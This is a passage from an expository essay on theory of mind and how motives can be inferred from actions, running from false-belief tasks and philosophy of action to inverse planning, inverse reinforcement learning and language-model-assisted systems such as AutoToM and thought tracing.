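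Defenders of the false-belief task replied that autistic children often pass the photograph task but fail the one about Sally, which suggests that beliefs pose a separate problem. The comparison is also imperfect, because the photograph correctly shows where the toy was when the child took the picture, while Maxi is wrong about where the chocolate is now. Even so, the photograph task is a useful control for both children and machines. If they find photographs and beliefs equally easy, they may just be good at keeping track of old information.

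### The dispute about autism

Baron-Cohen and his colleagues took the results of their 1985 study as evidence that autistic people lack a theory of mind. The claim spread to psychology textbooks and court cases. Gernsbacher and Yergeau argue in *Empirical Failures of the Claim* (2019) that it is unfounded and harmful.

Critics point out that many children who aren't autistic also have trouble with false-belief tasks, including children who are blind or deaf and those with language impairments, epilepsy or cerebral palsy. Yet many autistic people pass. Language skills seem to account for much of this variation, and in some studies a child's vocabulary predicted success better than whether the child was autistic. Other tests can have the same problem. In one study, people judged what someone was feeling from a photograph of the eyes, and the best predictor of their scores was how well they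 could read difficult words aloud.

Gernsbacher and Yergeau also say that some of the most important findings have not held up. One of their examples is a 1986 study in which Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith tried to avoid the problem of language by asking children to put pictures in order. Some of the pictures showed only physical events, such as a rock rolling down a hill. The researchers considered these the simplest, yet typically developing children got fewer than half of them right, while autistic children did almost perfectly. Because the comparison group did so badly on the easy items, it is a poor basis for conclusions about the hard ones.

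Some defenders of the original claim suggested that autistic people who pass use language to work out the answer without really understanding minds. Gernsbacher and Yergeau find this hard to believe, since difficulty with communication is part of the definition of autism. In *The autistic child's theory of mind*, Baron-Cohen tested the minority who had passed. They did badly when they had to say what one person thought about another person's thoughts, and he proposed that autism might involve a delay in developing theory of mind. But these harder questions usually need longer sentences, so difficulty with language could explain these results too. Baron-Cohen has since acknowledged that difficulty with theory of mind may not be specific to autism.

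If weak language skills can make people look worse at understanding minds than they are, strong language skills may make a language model look better at it than it is.

### Is knowledge more basic than belief?

Phillips and Norby think the philosophers who replied to Premack and Woodruff found the right problem, but researchers settled on too narrow a solution. A good test has to separate what the other individual understands from what the observer knows, which can be done with ignorance as well as false belief. In everyday life, people are more often interested in what others know, have seen or remember than in what they falsely believe. A surprise party works because the guest of honour doesn't know about it, even if she has no false belief about what will happen that evening.

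Phillips and Norby describe an experiment with free-ranging monkeys in Puerto Rico, which could steal a grape from either of two boxes covered in bells. The experimenters had silenced the bells on one box. When the man guarding the grapes had his head down and could not see, 12 of 14 monkeys went for the silent box. When he was looking straight at them, only 5 of 16 did. The monkeys seemed to care about noise only when he would learn something new from it. Phillips and Norby consider this good evidence of theory of mind, although it does not involve false belief.

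In 2021, Phillips and a larger group of colleagues extended the argument, proposing that representing what others know is more basic than representing what they believe, partly because children and other primates pass tests of knowledge more readily than tests of belief. However, the monkeys might also have used a rule, such as avoiding noise near people who are looking away. The ManyBabies results also pose a problem for this view, since toddlers' eye movements did not show the expected difference even between knowledge and ignorance.

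Knowing that someone is ignorant also lets an observer predict only part of what he will do. If she knows only that Maxi doesn't know where the chocolate is, she can predict that he won't go straight to the drawer, but not that he will go to the cupboard. To predict that, she needs to know where he thinks it is. So the idea of knowledge may well develop first and matter more from day to day, but people need the idea of belief to explain why someone makes one mistake rather than another.

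### What the tasks leave out

Children who hear the story already know that Maxi wants his chocolate, so they only have to work out what he believes and combine it with that desire. In ordinary life, the desire is often the harder part to work out, and the part people most want to know about. Westra gives the example of someone asking why Sally opened a cookie jar. The natural answer is that she wanted a cookie, and her belief that there were cookies in the jar is too obvious to mention. He also describes experiments by Anna Papafragou and her colleagues in which adults and children seldom mentioned beliefs when describing what people were doing in short scenes, unless something drew their attention to those beliefs.

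The tasks also require children to reason from mental states to an action, whereas working out a person's motives requires the reverse. Suppose Maxi comes in and goes to the cupboard, and nobody has mentioned chocolate. He might want a glass or a biscuit, or he might open that cupboard every time he comes into the kitchen. A child who had passed every task described here might still not know which explanation was right.

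## What is the difference between predicting behaviour and modelling the reasons for it?

Someone who knows Maxi's routine can predict that he will go to the kitchen cupboard without knowing what he wants from it. Working out why he goes is harder, and philosophers disagree about what that involves. Some think that the reason for an action is one of its causes. Daniel Dennett thinks that having beliefs and desires simply means behaving in ways that others can predict by attributing those beliefs and desires. This disagreement affects what a machine would have to do to show that it understands why people act.

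### Reasons as answers to a question

Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), defines intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies in the sense where a positive answer "gives a reason for acting" (quoted in O'Brien, *Actions and questions*). A man who has knocked a cup off a table might say that he did it because he was startled, which answers the question "Why?" but doesn't give a reason for acting. Anscombe saw that the definition could become circular, since it is hard to say what a reason for acting is without mentioning intentional action.

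When we ask why someone is doing something, the answer is often a fuller description of the same action. Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* gives the example of a man moving his arm up and down. Asked why, he says he is pumping water, and asked why he is doing that, he says he is replenishing the house's supply. He may also be wearing out the handle, but that would not answer either question. The same act can be intentional under one description and not under another, as when Oedipus intentionally struck a man but unintentionally struck his father. A system could therefore predict every movement of the man's arm without working out that he is pumping water to replenish the house's supply.

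Anscombe also distinguished stating an intention from estimating what will happen, according to how the speaker would justify each. If the woman in the shop example says "I'm going to the far shop", she can justify this by giving her reasons for going, such as that its food is better or that the near shop is closed. Her neighbour, who says "She's going to the far shop", can justify it with evidence that she will go, such as that she has gone there every day for a month. He could also try to state her reasons, but he might be wrong, and so might she, since people sometimes misunderstand their own motives. We can use Anscombe's question to identify the kind of answer that gives a reason, but not to determine which of several such answers is true.

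### Reasons as causes

In the early 1960s, many philosophers thought that reasons could not be causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, they held that causal explanations refer to laws, whereas giving a reason shows how an action fits into a larger pattern of rational behaviour. *Reasons, actions, and the will* gives the example "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude". These philosophers would have denied that this explanation gives a cause of his kneeling. Donald Davidson did more than anyone to overturn this view, in his 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes".

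Davidson called the belief and desire that explain an action its "primary reason". He pointed out that someone can have a reason to do something and do it, but not for that reason. Suppose the woman likes the far shop's food enough to walk there for it, and also thinks the near shop is closed. Either reason would make sense of her walk. But today she is thinking only about getting lunch quickly, and she walks on because she thinks the near shop is closed. On Davidson's account, this belief and her wish for lunch caused her to walk on, and her liking for the food did not. Philosophers who reject his account have to say what else "because" could mean here. They cannot just appeal to the larger pattern of her behaviour, because both reasons fit it.

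Telling her that the near shop is open will often show why she was walking to the far one, but not always. She might stop, remember how much she likes the far shop's food, and walk on, even though until then she had been going there because she believed the near shop was closed. Interventions are therefore good evidence about someone's reasons, but a single result can mislead.

Davidson's account also has a well-known problem, that of deviant causal chains, which Speaks (2004) discusses in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*. In an example Davidson himself later gave, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope, and believes that he could do this by loosening his grip. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His belief and desire caused his grip to loosen, but he did not loosen it for a reason, or even intentionally. A reason apparently has to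 cause an action in the right way, and philosophers still disagree about what the right way is. A causal model that had only an arrow from beliefs and desires to bodily movements would not distinguish this climber from one who loosened his grip on purpose.

### How people explain what others do

People draw a similar distinction in everyday speech. In *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior* (2007), Malle, Knobe and Nelson compare "Anne studied for the test all night because she wanted to do well" with a sentence saying that she was nervous about the results because she wanted to do well. The same desire explains both, but Anne chose to study and did not choose to be nervous, just as the climber did not choose to loosen their grip.

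In *Folk Theory of Mind*, Malle (2005) found that people explain intentional actions in three main ways. About 80% of the time they give the person's reasons. For example, they might say that Kim didn't vote because she thought none of the candidates was trustworthy. They may instead describe the history behind the reasons, such as that Kim's whole family is apolitical. Or they may say what enabled the action to succeed, such as that a basketball player hit her free throws because she had practised all week.

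A person must be aware of their reasons for acting, but need not be aware of other influences on their behaviour. Malle and colleagues point out that it makes no sense to say Anne invited Ben to dinner because he had helped paint her room if she did not know he had helped. But Kim's family could have influenced her without her ever thinking about it.

How people explain an action depends on what they are asked, what they know and the impression they want to give. When Malle and his co-workers asked how a difficult action had been possible, 95% of the explanations mentioned enabling factors, compared with 10% when they asked for what reason the person had done it. People mention the history behind the reasons more often when explaining someone else's action than their own, presumably because they often don't know the other person's reasons. They mention reasons, especially beliefs, to make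 someone look rational, and background factors to make the person look less responsible. Written explanations are therefore an imperfect record of why people acted, which matters for language models because they learn from many such explanations.

All three kinds of explanation can be true of the same walk. The woman may go to the far shop because she likes its food, because she grew up eating that kind of food, and because she has an hour for lunch. If her employer cut the break to twenty minutes, she would stop going, even though she still liked the food. The belief–desire graph includes only one of these explanations, her liking for the food.

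### Prediction as the test of belief

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes a method of predicting behaviour that he calls the intentional strategy, or "intentional stance". The observer treats something as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett thinks that anything whose behaviour this method predicts reliably, and in a wide range of cases, really has beliefs and desires.

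Dennett argues that attributing beliefs and desires to people gives us predictions that we could not get in any other practical way. In his example, a woman answers the telephone and says, "Oh, hello dear. You're coming home early?" She asks the caller to pick up some wine, and mentions that he is bringing his boss to dinner. Anyone who hears her can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people in it, one of them carrying a bottle. One objection is that the method also works on a lectern. We could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and correctly predict that it will not move. Dennett replies that we already knew it would not move, and chose the belief and desire to fit.

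Dennett imagines Martians who could predict human behaviour by calculating the movements of every particle involved. He argues that they would still miss what some actions have in common unless they thought about what people believe and want. For example, a stockbroker can order 500 shares with many different finger movements or sounds, and the effect on the market will be much the same. The Martians could predict each movement without seeing that they were all ways of placing the same order. Dennett therefore thinks that beliefs are objective, even though we can recognise them only by predicting behaviour from what people believe and want.

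Dennett's view can accommodate most of what Davidson says about the woman. Two attributions that predict today's walk equally well may predict different behaviour if someone tells her the near shop is open, and the better attribution predicts well across all such cases. Dennett and Davidson differ more when no attribution works well. When people deceive themselves, for example, Dennett thinks there may be no fact about exactly what they believe.

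His test concerns behaviour, but he argues that a system can pass it only if its internal structure meets strict constraints. A simple thermostat could control the water level in a tank just as well as the heat in a room, so there is little reason to say that it has beliefs about heat. If engineers gave it eyes to spot shivering people, enough geography to expect cold in Winnipeg in December, and the job of buying its own fuel, it would need a much more complicated internal structure, which would eventually suit only heating a room.

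We can apply the same test to a machine that observes people. On Dennett's view, the machine believes that the woman thinks the near shop is closed if we can reliably predict what it says and does in many different situations by attributing that belief to it. We could check this without looking inside the machine.

### The right answers from the wrong process

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argued that behaviour alone is never enough to make a machine intelligent, even if it can respond sensibly to whatever anyone types to it. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. Block imagines programmers listing every conversation in which one side's replies are sensible, such as those his Aunt Bertha might give. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with it and prints the next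 line. Each time the person answers, the machine finds one that begins with the whole conversation so far and does the same. It would pass any hour-long test, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that the intelligence in its answers is that of the programmers.

He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by using each one's moves against the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but they are not evidence that he understands chess.

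Block argues that such a machine only has to be logically possible, because he is criticising a definition of intelligence. This is his answer to the usual objection that nobody could build one. He supposes that there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful sentences of twenty words and that a conversation contains 100 of them, which gives (10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>100</sup>, or 10<sup>1500</sup>, possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

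Dennett proposed adding to the definition the condition that the machine must produce sensible answers without a search that grows exponentially as the conversation gets longer. Block replied that this concedes his point, because the condition is about how the machine works inside. He also thought the condition was hard to state properly. A cleverly shortened list might qualify if the machine only has to delay exponential growth for long enough, but people might not qualify if they have to avoid it altogether.

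Block is right that the definition fails, but Dennett's condition is more useful for judging machines people could build, since none of them could store a separate answer for every conversation.

### Matching answers and matching computations

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, make a related distinction to explain why researchers disagree about whether language models have theory of mind. Suppose people see an action *A* and use a mental procedure *f* to infer a mental state *M*, so that *f*(*A*) = *M*. A language model given a description of the same action uses its own procedure *f*′ to infer *M*′. Behaviour-matching means the model gives the same answer as people (*M*′ = *M*), and computation-matching means it uses the same procedure (*f*′ = *f*).

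Multiplication illustrates the difference. A program might look up every answer in a table and add a new entry whenever it got a problem wrong. Its score would keep rising, but it would never learn to multiply. People also recall some answers from memorised times tables, but they can work out products they have never seen.

Another of their examples is the mirror test, in which researchers put a red dot on the forehead of a child or an animal and show it a mirror. If the child or animal touches its own forehead, they conclude that it recognises itself. An engineer could program a robot to touch its forehead whenever it detected a red dot. The robot would pass, but this would not show that it recognised itself, or that the test was a bad one for children. The same could be true of a language model that passes a false-belief task.

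Hu and colleagues distinguish three things people may mean when they say that a language model "has theory of mind":

- It attributes the same mental states as people do.
- It also uses the same computations as people to reach them, whatever those are.
- Those computations are also theory-like, meaning that they use a model of how mental states produce actions and work backwards from an action to the mental states behind it.

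Each meaning includes the one before. Hu and colleagues think that most evidence for theory of mind in language models supports only the first meaning, while most evidence against it challenges the second. Both sets of results could therefore be correct.

They sensibly want researchers to study computations, but the human procedure is a demanding standard and may be the wrong one. Psychologists don't agree on what that procedure is. If people mostly simulate each other or rely on habits and stereotypes, no machine could have theory of mind in the third sense, because people wouldn't have it either. Block also allows that Martians could be intelligent even if their minds worked very differently from ours. Similarly, a machine could have an accurate causal model of why people act without reasoning about them as people do. For inferring motives, getting the causes right matters more than working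 like a human mind.

### A table for every change

A woman might keep going to a far shop because she thinks the nearer one is closed. A record of her past trips and a causal model that includes this belief both predict that she will go to the far shop again. If a neighbour tells her that the nearer shop is open, only the causal model predicts that she will switch to it.

If she goes in, the causal model's prediction was right and the record's was wrong. If she walks on, the causal model was wrong about her. Failing such a test therefore doesn't show that a system has no theory of someone's reasons, because it may have a wrong one. A wrong causal model can sometimes predict behaviour less accurately than a simple record.

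Someone could improve the record by adding facts such as what the woman has been told, whether she trusts the person who told her, what each shop sells and how long her break is. Thirty such yes-or-no facts would allow more than a billion possible situations (2<sup>30</sup>), and a year of lunches would cover at most 365 of them. To complete the table, someone would have to work out what she would do in the rest, probably by thinking about what she believes and wants. The causal model would then be in that person's head, just as the intelligence of Block's machine was in its programmers.

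The finished table would show what she would do if someone changed her situation, not just which things usually occur together. A researcher could use it to work out which changes matter and why. But the table would not use beliefs or desires to produce its answers, and it would be useless if something happened that its columns did not cover, such as a third shop opening between the other two. A causal model would not automatically give the right answer either, but it would show that the researcher needs to find out whether she knows about the new shop and whether she would like what it sells.

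If the table had an entry for every possible change, including every question about why she acted, testing its answers could not distinguish it from a causal model. Block would still say that it understood nothing, and he would have a good case, because it would only be repeating what others had worked out. But no real system could hold such a table. A language model can respond to far more situations than it could store separately, so it must use a more compact method. That might be a causal model or a large collection of rules of thumb. Block suggested that a machine could get through many conversations with a fairly small list of replies and a "bag of tricks".

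Testing a system in unfamiliar situations can help to show whether it models people's reasons or only predicts their behaviour. Hu and colleagues recommend a set of tests called AGENT, in which a system might learn from scenes where someone saves effort by crossing a pit on a bridge, and then have to predict what someone will do when a barrier has a hole in it. Understanding that people avoid unnecessary effort would help the system make this prediction, but a rule about bridges would not. Similarly, a system that had learned only that people go into a shop once someone tells them it is open would make the wrong prediction about a woman who heard this from a neighbour she knew to be a liar.

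## How can motives be computed from actions?

An observer who wants to know why a woman walked past one shop to reach another can start with the easier task of predicting what she would probably do if she had a certain belief and a certain desire. After doing this for several combinations, the observer can judge which one best accounts for what she did. Cognitive scientists call this method inverse planning. It reverses planning, which goes from beliefs and desires to an action.

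### From mental states to an action

Let *h* be a hypothesis about the woman's beliefs and desires, and let *a* be something she could do, here going to the near shop or to the far one. A simple forward model gives each action a utility, a number for how worthwhile it seems to her:

*U*(*a*, *h*) = *p<sub>h</sub>*(*a*) × *r<sub>h</sub>*(*a*) − *c*(*a*)

The reward *r<sub>h</sub>*(*a*) represents her desire, measured by how much she would value lunch from that shop if *h* is true. Her belief is *p<sub>h</sub>*(*a*), the probability she gives to the shop being open. The cost *c*(*a*) is the effort of walking there. Rewards and costs must be in the same arbitrary units so that the model can subtract one from the other.

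People do not always pick the best option, and an observer never knows everything that affects them. The model therefore turns utilities into probabilities, usually with a formula called the softmax rule:

*P*(*a* | *h*) = *e*<sup>*βU*(*a*, *h*)</sup> / Σ<sub>*a*′</sub> *e*<sup>*βU*(*a*′, *h*)</sup>

Here *P*(*a* | *h*) is the probability that she does *a* if *h* is true, *e* is the constant of about 2.718, and Σ adds up the same term for every action *a*′ open to her. The choice sensitivity *β* sets how reliably she picks the better option. When *β* is zero she chooses at random, and when it is very high she almost never picks a worse option.

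### Working backwards

Bayes' rule reverses the model:

*P*(*h* | *a*) = *P*(*a* | *h*) × *P*(*h*) / Σ<sub>*h*′</sub> *P*(*a* | *h*′) × *P*(*h*′)

*P*(*h*) is the prior, how probable the hypothesis seemed before she acted, and *P*(*h* | *a*) is the posterior, how probable it seems afterward. The sum runs over every hypothesis *h*′ the observer is considering, which makes the posteriors add up to 1.

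Suppose that *β* is 1, that reaching the near shop takes 1 unit of effort and reaching the far shop takes 4, and that the observer considers three explanations. The woman may prefer the far shop's food, valuing lunch there at 10 and lunch at the near shop at 2. She may value lunch at either shop at 5. Or she may prefer the near shop, valuing lunch there at 10 and lunch at the far shop at 5, but believe that the near shop is closed. The observer gives the first two explanations a prior of 0.45 each and the third only 0.10, because people usually know whether a shop close to home is open.

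In the third case she expects nothing from the near shop, so its utility is 0 × 10 − 1 = −1. The far shop's utility is 5 − 4 = 1. The probability that she walks to the far shop is then *e*<sup>1</sup> / (*e*<sup>1</sup> + *e*<sup>−1</sup>), or about 0.88. The other two rows work the same way.

| Explanation | Utility of near shop | Utility of far shop | Probability of walking to far shop | Prior | Prior × probability | Posterior |
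|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the far shop | 1 | 6 | 0.993 | 0.45 | 0.447 | 0.80 |
| Likes both equally | 4 | 1 | 0.047 | 0.45 | 0.021 | 0.04 |
| Prefers the near shop but thinks it is closed | −1 | 1 | 0.881 | 0.10 | 0.088 | 0.16 |

So an observer who sees her walk to the far shop should be about 80% confident that she prefers its food. The probability that she likes both equally drops from 0.45 to 0.04, because someone with no preference would probably have saved herself the walk. If the shops stood side by side, at a cost of 1 each, the same choice would lower that probability only to 0.29. The result also depends on the priors. An observer who started with all three explanations equally likely would end up at 0.52 for the preference and 0.46 for the false belief, nearly undecided between the two.

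### Telling her that the shop is open

The observer predicts what she will do next by averaging the three explanations' predictions, weighted by each explanation's posterior probability. If nothing changes, the probability that she goes to the far shop again tomorrow is 94%.

Now a neighbour tells her that the near shop is open, and she believes him. In the third explanation, this changes *p<sub>h</sub>* for the near shop from 0 to 1 and nothing else. The near shop's utility rises to 9, compared with 1 for the far shop, so she will almost certainly go into the near shop. If she prefers the far shop's food, she will almost certainly walk on. The overall probability that she goes to the far shop falls to 80%.

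If she goes into the near shop, the probability that she had thought it was closed rises from 0.16 to 0.79. If nobody had spoken to her and she had walked to the far shop again, the probability would have fallen only to 0.15.

In the third explanation, the observer supposed that the woman valued the near shop's food at 10, but this number had no effect on the original inference because the model multiplied it by zero, since she thought the shop was closed. Her walk would have been exactly as probable with a value of 1 or 100. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes the same effect in a model of someone who may not know that a noodle shop has closed. If she does not believe it is open, an observer can't learn from her route how much she likes noodles. The prediction that the woman will turn into the near shop therefore depends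 on the assumed value of 10, and with a value of 1 she would probably still walk on.

### Do people make the same inferences?

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) compared this kind of calculation with the judgements of 16 people. The participants watched a dot move through a simple maze towards one of three marked places. The experimenters told them that each dot was an intelligent alien with a goal. When the animation paused partway, they rated how likely each goal was.

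The model was a longer version of the shop calculation. Each step carried a penalty proportional to its length, and the value of a step included the penalties for the rest of the route. Computer scientists call this a Markov decision problem, which specifies the possible situations, the actions available in each, where those actions lead, and the penalties or rewards they bring.

Some mazes had a wall with a gap in it. If an alien walked around the wall, people doubted that it was going to B, since it could have reached B sooner through the gap. Even when its last few steps were equally consistent with going to A or B, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B. Under a simple rule based only on the latest step, the two were about equally likely.

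Across all 99 animations, though, this simple rule's ratings had a correlation of 0.96 with people's, where 1 would be a perfect match. The best version of inverse planning, which allowed the alien to change goals, reached 0.97, and a version with one fixed goal reached only 0.82. Most paths pointed clearly to one goal, so the methods differed only on a few. When a second group of people judged what the alien had been aiming for earlier on its path, the changing-goal version reached 0.95 and the simple rule 0.91.

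A third experiment distinguished between them more clearly. People saw an alien reach the same place several times, sometimes making a detour through the same spot, and predicted its route from a new starting point. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with those of a version of the model in which aliens could have a subgoal, such as an errand on the way home. The correlation was 0.54 for both the changing-goal version and the simple rule, and −0.03 for the fixed-goal version. So inverse planning could explain all three sets of judgements, but only because Baker and colleagues used a different definition of a goal for the third.

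The aliens could see the whole maze, so they were never mistaken about it. In the 2017 study that produced the belief–desire graph, Baker and colleagues used a character who could be mistaken. A hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck. He walks past it and around a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. People concluded that he most wanted Mexican food and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, although no such truck appears in the scene.

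Sixteen people judged the student's desires and beliefs in 73 scenes like this. In a second experiment, 176 people saw only someone's route and had to work out where three hidden food carts were. Baker and colleagues also tested two versions of their model, each with a part removed, and a formula that used only the direction of movement. The table gives each one's correlation with people's judgements.

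| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Without false or uncertain beliefs | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Without any cost of walking | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Direction of movement only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Removing beliefs from the model made it worse at predicting people's ratings of desires too, as one would expect if people work out the two together. The movement formula did about as well as the full model on beliefs, but it needed ten adjustable weights in the first experiment and 48 new ones in the second, while the full model applied the same principles to both experiments. The full model was less precise about desires than 0.91 suggests, because within each of the seven types of scene, its predictions had almost no relation to the small differences in people's ratings.

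These correlations measure agreement with people's judgments. The student was a triangle on a screen, so it had no true motive that anyone could infer correctly.

### Costs and rewards in childhood

Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The naïve utility calculus*, argue that from early childhood, and perhaps from infancy, people assume that others choose whatever brings them the most reward after subtracting the cost. They present this as a theory of how people think others decide, and accept that real decisions often differ.

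The assumption makes some choices much more revealing than others. Someone who climbs to a high shelf for an orange must want it quite a lot, while someone who takes one from the table may want it a lot or only slightly. Turning down an orange within easy reach suggests little interest in it, but leaving one on the high shelf is weak evidence either way.

Five-year-olds seem to understand this. In one experiment, a puppet chose crackers over cookies when both were equally close, but chose cookies when the cookies were closer. The children said it preferred crackers, even though it had picked each treat once. In another, the children learned that one puppet liked crackers more than cookies and that a second liked them equally. The crackers were on a high box and the cookies on a low one, and both puppets took the cookies. When asked which puppet could not climb, the children chose the one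 that preferred crackers, though neither puppet had tried to climb. The children could not have reached either answer just by counting choices.

Even two-year-olds took effort into account when judging character. They saw one puppet start a musical toy on the first try and another succeed only after several. Both puppets then refused to help a parent with the toy. The children thought the clumsier puppet was nicer, presumably because helping would have been harder for it.

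There can also be more than one way to divide the same behaviour into costs and rewards. The woman may enjoy walking to the far shop, which would make the walk part of the reward. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest that people start by assuming that actions are costly and outcomes rewarding, and look for another explanation only if this one fails. A program with only the first assumption would mistake her enjoyment of the walk for a liking for the far shop's food.

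### Learning from behaviour

Computer scientists came to the same problem through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A programmer usually writes the reward function, which assigns a value to each outcome. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first widely used algorithms for it in 2000. Given what an agent does in each situation and how its actions change the world, their algorithms find reward functions that would make this behaviour the best available. Many functions meet this condition, including one that values every outcome equally, so Ng and Russell preferred those under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin.

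The basic method assumes that the agent knows its situation and chooses perfectly, so it would misread actions based on a false belief, just as a machine with only the teleological stance would. Later methods allow for false beliefs, random errors and, as in the work of Evans and colleagues, biases such as giving in to temptation.

In 2018, Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues at DeepMind trained a neural network called ToMnet to predict the behaviour of simulated agents without a hand-written model of planning. The agents moved around small grids to reach coloured objects. One part of the network summarised an agent's past episodes, another summarised its current one, and a third used both summaries to predict what the agent would do next. Some agents could see only nearby squares. If the object they wanted changed position while out of view, they kept heading for its old position. ToMnet learned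 to predict this, much as children learn to predict where Sally will look for her marble.

Nobody had programmed the idea of belief into ToMnet, but it had learned from a very large number of episodes in a world where agents made mistakes for only a few reasons. It could have predicted their actions with an associative theory of mind, by learning which movements tend to follow when an object moves out of an agent's sight. Inverse planning needs far less data because the researcher has already specified how beliefs, desires and costs produce actions.

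### Using language models to suggest explanations

That advantage depends on having a short list of possible beliefs and goals. A maze with three marked places provides one, but a story about ordinary life does not. In 2025, two research groups used language models to supply the missing list.

*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that answers questions about a person in a story. The language model GPT-4o picks out what happened and proposes which mental states matter. It suggests a few possibilities for each and estimates probabilities, such as how likely the person's action would be given a certain belief and goal. The program then combines these estimates using Bayes' rule. If the answer is too uncertain, it adds another mental state or goes back to an earlier moment in the story.

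It decides when to stop by giving its model of the person a score:

Score = −*H* − *α* × *n*

*H* is the entropy of the answer, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one answer is certain. The model contains *n* mental states, and *α* is a small penalty for each one. In one story, a florist named Kavya sees fresh roses, and a monkey damages them without her knowing. She then starts arranging a bouquet. The program has to work out whether she believes the roses are fresh. Its first model covered only what Kavya saw and believed, and it gave each answer a probability of 0.5. The entropy of an even split between two answers is 0.693, and the penalty was 0.04, so the score was −0.733, below the required −0.693. The program therefore added Kavya's goal and her action to the model, since a florist who wants a beautiful bouquet would be unlikely to use roses that she knew were damaged.

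On five sets of test questions, AutoToM answered 80.9% correctly, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o alone. The score was only slightly higher, at 82.7%, when the researchers chose the mental states by hand instead of letting AutoToM choose them. The gain over GPT-4o was largest on MMToM-QA, which describes people searching for things at home, where the score rose from 44.0% to 75.5%. On the short stories of BigToM, it rose only from 82.4% to 86.9%. A later version, which Zhang and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference, also did better than large reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This version's confidence in its answers was similar to people's.

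However, the score rises with the program's certainty, so adding an irrelevant goal would raise the score if it made the program more certain of a wrong answer. The program also chooses from a fixed list of goals, beliefs, observations and beliefs about other people's minds, which leaves out habits and emotions. Zhang and colleagues report that it sometimes misses a relevant mental state or suggests irrelevant possibilities.

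The second system, thought tracing, follows a person through a story one event at a time. In *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025), a language model first notes what the person could perceive at each point, then writes four guesses about the person's thoughts. After each action, it rates how likely the action would be under each guess, on a six-option scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely". The program turns the ratings into weights, drops weak guesses and copies strong ones, and the language model revises the guesses for the next event. At the end, the program adds a summary of the guesses to the story, and a model uses the combined text to answer questions.

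With this help, GPT-4o's score on a reworded set of false-belief stories rose from 59.5% to 76.0%, compared with 67.0% when it was asked to reason step by step. Most of the benefit seems to have come from writing down what the person could perceive, since removing that step lowered the score by 16.2 points, while removing the weighting lowered it by 4.2.

The results for motives were much worse. Kim and colleagues used 200 questions from MMToM-QA, some about what a person believed and some about the person's goal, meaning what they were looking for. Each question offers two answers, so guessing would score about 50%. Thought tracing on its own improved all four language models on beliefs but made all four worse on goals. Llama 3.3, for example, rose from 50.0% to 59.8% on beliefs and fell from 42.9% to 27.6% on goals. When the models also reasoned step by step after the tracing, three of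 the four beat their original scores on goals, but all four stayed below 50%.

The models often assumed that an object the person kept coming across was the one they wanted. But someone who sees a wine glass, leaves it where it is and goes on opening cupboards is probably looking for something else. An explicit planning model infers this easily, because a person who wanted the glass could have taken it and stopped searching. Thought tracing instead relies on a language model to judge how well each guess explains an action, so poor judgements lead to poor weights.

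Both groups tested language models released in 2024 or early 2025. Current models are much more capable, and may gain less from this kind of help or make better judgements when using it.

### Missing explanations and irrational people

Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the explanations on the list, so the result cannot show that the right one is missing. Suppose the woman now goes to the far shop out of habit and no longer likes its food. An observer with the three explanations in the table would still be 80% confident that she prefers it. If she were told that the near shop is open, she would walk on as usual, and the observer's confidence in the wrong explanation would rise above 99%. To find the mistake, the observer would have to think of habit and look for a case where habit and preference predict different actions, such as a day when the far shop changes its menu.

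A longer list also takes more computing, because the program needs a plan for every combination of possible belief and desire. The people in the second food experiment had only three carts to locate, two of which might be closed, but that still made 24 possible arrangements. Finding the best plan for someone who cannot see everything is impractical in most larger problems, and Baker and colleagues used approximations even for these small ones.

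The other assumption is that people are roughly rational. The choice sensitivity *β* allows for random slips, but someone who makes the same mistake every day will look like someone who wants the result. Baker and colleagues left five of the 78 scenes made for their first food experiment out of the analysis because they showed behaviour that no rational student would have produced. They think the assumption works best for simple movements towards things like food, where people may plan efficiently and expect others to do the same. In many experiments on economic choices, people do not behave rationally, and an observer who assumes they do will misread what they want.

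## Can behaviour alone reveal what someone wants?

Inverse planning needs an assumption about how people act on what they want, usually that they choose roughly rationally. An observer who distrusted this assumption might try to learn from behaviour both what someone wants and how good she is at getting it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this is impossible, however long the observer watches. A simpler problem arises even with people who always choose perfectly.

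### Many goals can explain one route

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent in a maze that always takes a shortest route to a place marked *x* and stays there. The agent may value only *x*, or it may also put a smaller value on another place, *y*, and go through *y* whenever a shortest route passes it. Both explanations fit everything the agent does in this maze, but moving the walls can show which is right. In one rearranged maze, the agent heads for *y* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* at most four, so it must place some value on *y*.

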